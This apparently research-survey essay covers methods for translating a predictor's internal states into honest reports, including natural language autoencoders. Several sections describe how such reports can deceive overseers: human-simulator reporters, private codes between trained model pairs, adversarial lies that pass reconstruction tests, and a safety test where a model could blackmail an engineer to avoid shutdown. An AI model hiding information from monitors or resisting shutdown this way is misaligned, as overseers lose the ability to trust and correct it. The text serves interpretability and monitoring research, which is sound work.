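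On this account, truth under the intended interpretation would rule out the impostor mappings. The author tentatively proposes training the reporter on the work of experts who interpret neural networks piece by piece, so that its reports have to fit the predictor's structure. Training it to describe the vault as it really is would instead amount to automating science, and wouldn't reveal what the predictor believes. The experts would also follow the predictor through its training and note when each concept first appears, much as a historian can trace "Neptune" to 1846. This turns the causal reply to Putnam into a research method, which suits networks better than languages because engineers can save a copy of a network at every stage. The author concedes that interpretability needs much more progress, and that the reporter would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes.

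Sometimes people's intentions don't determine which mapping is correct either. In 1763, people used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which nobody had yet told apart. Suppose an AI's plan would turn a lump of jadeite into nephrite, and the lump's owners ask whether the jade will still be in the vault. "Yes" is correct as they use the word, but they might care a great deal about the difference if they knew of it. The existence of several acceptable mappings could be useful information here. The author suggests that a reporter could evaluate its answer under each way people might later refine the word, and warn them when the results differ.

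### Why a complex language can be easier to translate

Putnam allows any reinterpretation, however strange. Researchers who hope to translate sperm whale calls have considered a narrower range of translations. Nobody has a whale dictionary or whale texts with English versions, so Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out when the plausibility of the English output could be enough to identify a good translator.

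To define success, they imagine a mermaid fluent in both languages and count a translation as an error whenever it differs from hers. They assume that the correct translator belongs to a known, finite family, and that no translator in the family gives two texts the same translation. They also assume a "prior", which scores how plausible a piece of English is as a translation from this animal. A language model could provide the scores, as long as it never rates a correct translation as impossible. The method runs every translator in the family on the recorded texts and keeps the one whose output is most plausible overall.

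In the paper's first model of language, each text states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which. The example has three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English ones, which state that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat small crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one Welsh sentence, and "sharks" is the only word that appears twice in an English one, so "siarc" probably means "shark". "Eog" is then "salmon" and "bennog" is "herring".

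Similar reasoning rules out the permutation of the diamond, the vault and the robber, which worked only because "is inside" changed its meaning along with the names. If "is inside" keeps its usual meaning, only one of the six ways of assigning the names gives all nine sentences their original truth values.

Now suppose that the English side has *n* things and the whale side has *r*, each with about *d* relations to the others. Let α measure how far the two sides agree about those relations, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement. With *m* recorded texts, there is at least a 99% chance that the error rate will be no more than a constant times

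log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

More recordings shrink only the second term, because the first reflects ambiguities that no amount of data can resolve. If two fish have the same prey and predators, nobody can tell which name belongs to which fish. Doubling the number of relations per thing halves the first term, because such coincidences become rarer. A complex language can therefore be easier to translate than a simple one, even when its speakers share less common ground with us. Simulations with up to ten things on each side showed the same pattern.

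The second model assumes only that a random fraction α of texts would be nonsense in either language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and nothing about the structure of the language. A wrong translator will sometimes turn a sensible text into nonsense, which reveals the error. If it mistranslates *k* texts, its chance of avoiding nonsense every time is roughly (1 − α)*ᵏ*. In a family of |Θ| translators, one that makes more than about ln|Θ|/α mistakes is therefore unlikely to avoid producing nonsense.

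Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 bits are enough to specify any translator in the family and that α is 10%. Ignoring constant factors, each surviving translator gets at most about 6,900 texts wrong. That is 7% of a language with 100,000 possible texts, but 0.7% of one with a million, provided the researchers have recorded enough texts. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, because some families contain ambiguities that the evidence cannot resolve.

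These results depend on the translator being much simpler than the language. A translator has to match words but doesn't need to know that calves nurse from their mothers, so it has little ability to invent a plausible story. A reporter with its own model of the world can invent one, and a human simulator's stories are plausible by construction. If people consider a doctored camera unlikely, a prior based on their judgement would also give an honest report of tampering a lower score than a false report that all is well. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that plausible output can't fully establish that a translation is correct, and describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

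### Testing a translator by shuffling its output

Three of the same researchers later turned the theory into a test in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025). They start from the problem that a language model may produce fluent English that has nothing to do with the original. They print three translations of an article in Santali, a language of South Asia. One is about a religion, another is about a railway line, and the third is about children who grew up among wild animals. Someone who can't read Santali can't tell which are invented.

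The ShufflEval test divides a text into segments, and the translator translates each one without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated segments in their original order with a random ordering of them, and picks the more coherent version. A translator that invents each segment separately should score no better than chance, or 0.5, because its inventions have no connection with the original order. A score above 0.5 suggests that the translation preserves some of the meaning.

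The researchers tried this on articles that also had English versions. Fifteen language models translated 100 Wikipedia articles, paragraph by paragraph, from ten languages with little training data. GPT-5 was the judge, comparing ten random orders for each translation. On untranslated English articles, it had picked the original order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5, so the test would hardly have worked with earlier models. For comparison, GPT-4 scored each translation against the article's English version. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be as unlike human ones as possible.

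| What the researchers compared | Correlation, Wikipedia | Correlation, invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average scores of languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The correlation on Wikipedia was only 0.54 for individual pairs of article and translator. The test is therefore much better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. Some of the noise comes from the comparison, since Wikipedia articles in different languages are rarely exact translations of each other.

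A translator can score well without translating well. If every segment began with a number, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly, though anyone who read the output would notice. A perfect translator can also fail if the original messages make as much sense in one order as in another, as they would if cows kept repeating "I'm here. Where are you?"

The test catches made-up translations because the translator can't see the other segments. It is hard to hide the other segments from a reporter, since the predictor's state at any one moment may contain the whole video. Even a reporter that saw one minute at a time could pass by describing what the camera showed in that minute. Footage of a faked diamond also has a sensible order, so this kind of reporter, a human simulator, would score well above chance.

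Paradise and colleagues also ask how much researchers lose by only recording animals instead of playing sounds to them and watching how they react. Such experiments can distress the animals. Suppose that a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, and that each experiment reveals at most one bit of information about the right translator. Researchers who only make recordings can then use a quarter of the budget to find a translator whose loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 0.05 higher than that of a translator found through experiments. The advantage of recording may disappear for fine distinctions, unfamiliar content and questions about what would have happened otherwise, which are the cases in which people would most want to question a predictor about the vault.

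### Concepts that two models must share

The theorem by Wentworth and Lorell, which supported the hope that a correct mapping exists, also bears on whether there is only one. It concerns a single concept instead of a whole language. For two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, a hidden variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets the theorem's two conditions:

- Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)
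- Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂

If one agent, Alice, has a variable that is a natural latent, and the other, Bob, has one that meets only the mediation condition, the theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. This is because Bob's variable determines anything the two observations have in common, and the redundancy condition makes Alice's variable one of those things.

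Alice can't get this guarantee with any weaker condition. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his hidden variable, since nothing about *X*₁ is left to explain once he knows it, or he could use *X*₂. Alice's variable therefore has to be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural latents, each is a function of the other. So for a given pair of observations, there is at most one natural latent, apart from the labels on its values. Putnam's permutation can therefore change only those labels. The theorem could match Alice's concept of temperature to Bob's without showing which of his values she calls "hot", but a few everyday examples would settle that.

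Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If Bob's variable misses the mediation condition by ε₁ bits, and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then knowing Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. When both errors are small, Bob's concept therefore almost determines Alice's.

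One worked example uses a coin that could have any bias, all equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches usually have the same majority, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

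Such averages can hide rare but serious errors. If two yes-or-no concepts differ at random in one case in a million, knowing one leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other. A search for plans that look good on camera could still pick out one of the rare cases where the concepts differ.

Wentworth and Lorell don't report any attempt to have people test the conditions, but parts of a test are easy to imagine. To test redundancy, two groups could each see a different half of the evidence, say whether the proposed concept applies, and compare their answers. To test mediation, researchers could collect cases in which the concept has the same value and check whether one half of the evidence still helps predict the other. If it does, the concept fails. Otherwise, it may have passed, or the researchers may have missed a subtle connection that a better predictor would find. The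 theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions, but people would consult a superhuman predictor because its predictions are better than theirs.

The choice of evidence matters even more. Suppose people test two concepts on separate frames of the SmartVault's video. "The camera shows a diamond" does well on redundancy because almost any single frame is enough to check it. "The diamond is in the vault" does worse because no frame reveals a perfect fake. The test would favour the first concept, which is the one a human simulator reports. To favour the second, people would have to include evidence that the fake doesn't affect, such as the weight on the pedestal or a jeweller's examination.

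## Translating into words and back again

The shuffling test uses only a translator's output, while a round-trip test also uses the original. The output is translated back, and someone compares the result with the original. The person comparing them doesn't need to know the language in between, so people who could never have produced the translation can run the test. Many people already do this when they have to write to an office or a support desk abroad.

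### Writing in a language you can't read

Zouhar and Bojar (2019), in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, studied eight Czech speakers who had at most a beginner's knowledge of German. They had to write German messages that described software faults or asked questions about a local authority's rules or encyclopedia articles. They typed in Czech, and a web page showed a machine translation into German and, below it, a translation of that German back into Czech. For the software faults, the page also highlighted words that were probably wrong. Participants could reword their Czech until they were satisfied or skip the task, and they skipped 8% of the time.

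A fluent German speaker then rated how well Germans would understand each message, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The participants' first complete versions averaged 3.85 and their final versions 2.77. The tool seems to have helped a good deal, though the comparison is rough. The researchers counted the longest earlier draft that ended in a punctuation mark as the first complete version, and the participants might have corrected some of these drafts anyway. Nobody did the tasks without the back-translation, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from it.

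Even so, 24% of the final translations got the worst possible score. The participants had approved all of them, and most said they had relied on the back-translation. They tried synonyms or simpler sentences when it looked wrong, but had little else to help them spot errors when it looked right.

Zouhar and Bojar point out that translating back can repair an error and so hide it. For example, the Czech word "jazyk" means both "language" and "tongue". Suppose a Czech speaker asks a German-speaking support desk how to change a program's language, and the translator picks "Zunge", the German word for the tongue in one's mouth. "Zunge" translates back into Czech as "jazyk", so the writer sees the original word and has no sign that the German is wrong.

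Researchers in 2026 still use back-translation, but as one warning sign among several. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. A panel of stronger models checked a sample of 3,000 translations against existing human translations and found 207 major errors. Metzger then tested how well various methods found these errors without the human translations. The table gives each method's AUC for telling translations with major errors from the rest.

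| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Back-translation into Pali | 0.824 |
| Rare wording in the original, plus disagreement with other translations | 0.820 |
| Both of these together | 0.832 |
| Direct scoring by models of the translators' own class | 0.885 |
| Direct scoring by stronger models | 0.970 |

Back-translation works, but it adds little to the method based on rare wording and disagreement. When Metzger flagged the riskiest 20% of translations by each method, back-translation caught 139 major errors, 128 of which the other method also caught. The figure for stronger models is inflated because the same three models also supplied the error labels. On 500 translations that Metzger labelled personally, their AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.789 for models in the translators' own class. This stronger-model check won't be available for the most capable predictor in existence.

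Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven sets of test questions and conversations into 11 languages. They back-translated a sample with an unrelated translation system, so that the two directions would be less likely to share mistakes. They also used automatic quality scores, a measure of similarity in meaning and a judge from another family of models, and they recommend all of these only for deciding what bilingual people should review. A separate language check found that 274 texts, 1.2% of the total, were still in English. Back-translation is a poor way to catch this failure, because untranslated text is likely to come back unchanged.

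### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models to turn a model's activations into English and the English back into activations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a narrow code, which here is ordinary text. Someone who uses a natural language autoencoder can read only this text in the middle of the round trip, whereas the Czech writers could read both ends but not the middle.

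Both halves start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads these passages but not the original text, and outputs a list of numbers.

Let *h* be the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction. Training tries to minimise the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

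*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

At each step, reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small errors. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the true activation from whatever the verbalizer wrote. To report the result, the researchers compare the error with that of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always outputs the average activation, *m*:

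fraction of variance explained = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the descriptions were no help. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the trained pair had an error of 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The formula does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. They therefore first trained the pair on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave a score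 of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training, which penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial way of writing, then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Claude Opus 4.5 saw the text but not the activations. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating an outsider's guesses about the target's thoughts, much as a human simulator would, and these guesses already score about half as high as the final descriptions. On tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative as later training raised the score, though sometimes only slightly. In one test, a reader who saw only the descriptions classified texts correctly 83% of the time at the start of joint training and 86% at the end.

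The round trip has one large advantage over training on human answers, because it tests a description against the model's own state. If the activations of the SmartVault's predictor encode a theft that the camera doesn't show, mentioning the theft can improve the reconstruction. But the size of the improvement depends on how much of the activations' variance the theft accounts for. If it accounts for 1% and the visible scene accounts for the rest, a description of the visible scene alone could score 0.99. At the scores that real autoencoders reach, nobody would notice that the theft had been left out.

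### Looking for hidden codes

Since the two halves train together, they could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for subtler codes by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. If a code relied on word choice or order, rewrites that preserve the meaning should lower the score a lot. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered it only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing the descriptions to two or three sentences or removing their contradictions lowered it more, but those changes also remove information.

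These tests can't rule out a code that consistently gives words the wrong meanings, as in Putnam's permutation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that if a verbalizer relabels its descriptions according to a fixed rule and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same. If both used "safe" to mean "gone", the reconstruction could be perfect while the description misled everyone who read it. Paraphrasing "safe" as "secure" might not expose the swap either. The warm start and the penalty on unusual writing make such a swap less likely.

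Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in an artificial setting. Small models read stories and marketplace reports that a program had made by filling in the blanks of a template, so the true content was always known. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing only that claim makes the reconstruction noticeably worse. A claim that is grounded but false is a sign of a code, because the reconstructor is relying on wording that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. In one run, the code used a blank whose value came after the point in the text where the activation was taken. The activation could not have contained that value, so the claim about it was passing on information about something else.

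Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. In the blanks with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is therefore a better test than paraphrasing, at least where codes are this strong. The monitorability study tested a similar swap on two autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. An outside reconstructor did as well as the original for Qwen2.5-7B but somewhat worse for Gemma-3-12B, which suggests that the Gemma pair had developed some conventions of its own.

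### False claims about the input

Even without a code, many of the descriptions contain false statements. One verbalizer, given a passage on Korean dynastic history, wrote that the text mentioned a chronicle that does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors usually fit the theme of the passage, and that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and check what they find by other methods.

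To test whether the reconstructor could help separate true claims from false ones, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual descriptions were so noisy that the test gives only weak evidence about whether any single claim is true. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training in Anthropic's models, although it should have fallen if training rewards true claims more than false ones.

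Dingeto tested individual claims in descriptions from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, and only about 2% of the replacements made the score noticeably worse. The true share of grounded claims is probably higher, because the score is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But other tests suggest that the gist of the text matters far more than its details. The score held up when the text was paraphrased but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general topic. The verbalizer may therefore have made up many details that were never in the activations.

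Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that confabulation can get worse as reconstruction improves. They repeated Anthropic's training method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model split each description into single claims and checked whether the original text supported them. It also counted writing faults, without seeing the original text. The researchers combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults into an index. Over the course of training, the correlation between this index and the reconstruction score was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

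The index partly measures bad writing, but the share of unsupported claims also rose. By the end it was between 78% and 84%, and in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released it was between 76% and 93%. These figures may overstate the problem, since the judge could count a true claim about the model's plans as unsupported if nothing in the text backed it up. The descriptions still contained useful information, since the judge could use them alone to pick the real continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

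It is unclear why confabulation rose in this study but stayed flat in Anthropic's, which used different models and a different judge. Both results count against the idea that a rising reconstruction score means more truthful descriptions. An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, described in the monitorability study, supports this more directly. They gave an autoencoder a warm start that taught it to make implausible claims. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

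### The blind spot of squared distance

Some of this comes from the way the score measures error. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is an arrow of length 1 that points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The reconstructor must output a single arrow, also of length 1. The squared error is 0 if the output points in the same direction as the activation, 4 if it points in the opposite direction, and 2 if the two are at a right angle.

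Without a description, a guess of "right" has an average error of (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2, and so does any other guess. If the verbalizer correctly describes the arrow as horizontal, that eliminates half of the possibilities, but a guess of "right" still has an average error of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If the verbalizer incorrectly describes the arrow as vertical, the reconstructor guesses up or down, and its error is again 2. The average score is therefore the same with a true description, a false one or none.

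In general, let μ be the average of the activations still possible given the description. The reconstructor's lowest possible average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, so adding information to the description increases the reward only if it makes μ longer. Narrowing the four arrows down to the two horizontal ones doesn't, because both sets average to zero. A report that either the diamond is safe or someone has faked the picture could be very useful to the vault's owner, but it might earn the verbalizer little or no reward if those two situations correspond to very different activations.

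To reward such reports, Lek and colleagues propose a method called Flow-NLA. Their reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, and tries to remove the noise. Suppose the blurred arrow lies about halfway between right and up. Without a description, the reconstructor has to compromise between the two, but if the description says "horizontal", it can choose "right". The verbalizer's reward adds up the results over many levels of noise. In the example, the reward for "horizontal" is the equivalent of one bit higher than for an empty description, which is exactly the amount of information the word carries.

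| Model | Unsupported claims, standard training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Right continuation picked, standard training | Right continuation picked, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful by this measure and had fewer writing faults. But most of their claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues don't think a richer reward guarantees truth. A false phrase that helps the reconstructor still earns a reward.

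### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. For example, a description might include two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. A human reader cares about the second, yet deleting it might not change the score. If someone replaced it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, any change in the score would depend on how much the new wording moved the reconstruction, not on whether the claim was true.

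Šekrst and Geld's argument is philosophical and they ran no experiment, but they find support in Anthropic's deletion test. Among false claims, those related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld would expect this if descriptions score well for bringing the reconstruction close to the right activation. On their account, true claims do better on average because they tend to bring it closest.

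The reconstructor adds to the problem because it is made from the target's layers and can infer what the description leaves out, much as the back-translator turned "Zunge" into the right Czech word. In the vault, a description might mention only that the picture flickers at minute 9 and is perfectly still afterwards. A reconstructor that can infer the theft from the flicker could rebuild the activation of a predictor that represents the theft. The round trip would then succeed even though the description the owner read didn't mention a theft.

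In the extreme case, the verbalizer could copy the entire input, and the reconstructor could repeat the target's computation from there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions quoted the input word for word. Their descriptions must stay under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the training texts are longer, so a complete copy would not fit, but a short description of the most informative details visible in the input would.

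The monitorability study measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a short true account. It then wrote false versions by changing one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Monitors had to rank the true account above the false ones. The study scored them on a scale where 0% is their performance with the wrong evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking.

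For Qwen, monitors that used the descriptions, or the activations through the autoencoder's reconstructor, scored 58% to 74% at picking the right conversation. Telling the true account from its close rivals was much harder. A language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the descriptions, but 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. Another monitor used the reconstructor to compare each account with the description. It did slightly better than chance on the original wording, but not significantly better once the true account was paraphrased.

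The verbalizer wasn't trained to rule out close alternatives, so this failure isn't surprising. It matters because the vault's owner needs to make this kind of distinction. "The diamond is on its pedestal" and "a copy of the diamond is on its pedestal" differ by a few words and would fit almost the same description. The conversations were also an easy case, since anyone could settle the question by reading them.

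### Making the model easier to read

Dingeto's proposed repair, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. It adds small linear predictors to the target during training. Each must predict a chosen fact from the activations, and its error counts towards the target's training loss, so the target learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial setting, verbalizers trained afterwards reported the chosen facts almost perfectly and developed no codes.

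On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the results were more mixed. The chosen facts were whether certain words had appeared in the recent text. After RECAP, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported had appeared there, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. A fresh probe did better than the verbalizer. It ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

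Dingeto also simulated an adversary who adds to a description whichever lie harms the reconstruction score least. The adversary avoided about 87% of the usual penalty for a lie. The probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.952, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The reconstruction score is therefore unsafe as a test of truth when someone is trying to beat it, but a separate reading of the activation can still work.

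For 64 chosen words, any harm to the model's ordinary predictions was too small to distinguish from zero. The larger drawback is that people have to choose the facts in advance and supply the right answers during training. A program can supply those answers when the fact is whether a word appeared in a text, but nobody can label the thefts that people can't detect. RECAP also shows only that the model stores a fact, not that it uses it.

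Šekrst and Geld would leave the autoencoders as they are and restrict what people may conclude from them. Each report would separate what identifies an activation from claims about what the activation does, because the reconstruction score can support only the identification. It would also state how often the verbalizer's checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. People should demand more evidence before acting on a description when the stakes are higher.

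Šekrst and Geld most want a check that can prove a description wrong and that the verbalizer could not have been trained to pass. If a description claims that an activation makes the model soften bad news, researchers should change the activation and see whether the model becomes blunter. The reconstructor can make this easier. Researchers can edit one clause of a description, reconstruct both versions, and use the difference between the reconstructions to decide how to change the activation. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score was never evidence for that clause, and researchers should mark it as unverified.

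## Testing a mapping on predictions and interventions

If people keep adjusting a mapping until it fits a set of cases, its fit with those cases is weak evidence that it is correct. A held-out test uses cases that played no part in building the mapping, so the mapping can fail. People first stop adjusting the mapping, then use it to predict what will happen in those cases, and only then check the results. If a prediction fails and they revise the mapping, they need new cases for the next test, because they have now used the old ones to build it.

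Suppose someone gives the count-watchers in the Game of Life a mapping that includes only one of the four shapes a glider goes through. A glider that has this shape at step 30 has it again at steps 34, 38 and 42, each time one cell further along the diagonal. On those steps, the mapping correctly predicts where the watchers will find a D. On the three steps in between, it implies that the D has vanished. A tester who checks only every fourth step, starting from step 30, will never see a failure. If the tester picks steps at random instead, each test has a three-in-four chance of revealing the mistake, and the chance of missing it five times in a row is about 0.1%.

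Suppose the mapping lists all four shapes of a glider that travels down and to the right, but none of the shapes for the other three directions. Picking steps at random won't reveal the omission if every glider in the test travels in that direction. The tester has to vary the direction too, which requires suspecting that direction matters.

Testing a mapping on a large random sample of situations can provide good evidence that it rarely fails. A mapping that fails in 0.1% of situations has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 such tests, so passing them all suggests a lower failure rate. This evidence applies only to situations like the ones sampled, not to plans that a search procedure picked.

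### Predicting the world, the model and the effect of an edit

Suppose an assistant proposes that a certain pattern in the activations of the SmartVault's predictor means "the diamond is gone". People could test this in several ways:

| What they predict | Prediction | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The pedestal will be empty | Open the vault |
| The model's behaviour | If the plan leaves out the thief, the predictor will forecast that a jeweller finds a real diamond tomorrow | Edit the plan and run the predictor again |
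| The effect of changing the model's internal state | If the thief stays in the plan but the pattern is gone, the predictor will make the same forecast | Erase the pattern and let the predictor finish |

Opening the vault shows whether an answer is true, but not whether the reporter got it from the predictor, since the reporter might have guessed it from its own knowledge of burglary. A faithful translation can also fail this test if the predictor is mistaken. Editing the plan tests an explanation of the predictor's behaviour, but someone who knows nothing about the activations could make the same prediction by reading the plan. Only the third test depends on what the pattern does inside the predictor.

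The Game of Life has a simple equivalent of this third test. One of a glider's shapes is a row of three live cells, with a fourth directly above the right end and a fifth one row higher, above the middle. If these five cells are the D, deleting the highest one should stop the D from reaching the next block of the grid. It does, because within three steps the other four cells turn into a ring of six cells that never moves.

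### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried similar edits on Claude Opus 4.6 with one of their natural language autoencoders. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". The autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

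To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned the original and edited descriptions, *z* and *z*′, back into activations and took the difference, Δ = *R*(*z*′) − *R*(*z*). They then pushed the model's real activation, *h*, in that direction at the line break only:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

Here α sets the size of the push relative to the size of the activation. At an α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But only about half the attempts succeeded, and some verses were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

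The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, write "mouse" when they used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An edit can therefore fail because it changes the wrong layer, even if the description is true. It can also succeed for the wrong reason, since the edited description contained the word "mouse" and might simply have made the model more likely to write that word, whether or not it had a plan.

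A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. They took descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the researchers concluded that it had changed what the model believed about the reward.

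A random vector is a weak control, though, because any push towards "penalty" might make the model more careful to do what the user asked. A stricter test would ask for an even number and also reward even numbers. If the edit changes the model's belief about the reward, the model should give more odd numbers, against the user's request. The original effect was also fragile. The share of even numbers varied greatly with the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

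### Whether a model suspects a test

The researchers could check the rhyme and the number because both were visible. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is harder to verify. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and voiced no suspicion, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

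Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken its suspicion that it was being tested, then counted how often the descriptions mentioned a test.

| What the researchers did | What they expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Compared 16 sets of tests with ordinary use | More mentions in the tests | Mentions in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and in 4% of ordinary coding sessions |
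| Added a "this is a test" vector to the activations, or subtracted it | More mentions after adding, fewer after subtracting | The expected change on all six sets they steered in both directions |
| Rewrote the prompts of 11 sets to look more realistic | Fewer mentions | The same number or fewer on all 11, though some differences may be noise |

On seven of the ten sets in the first row, the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed signs of suspicion on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude.

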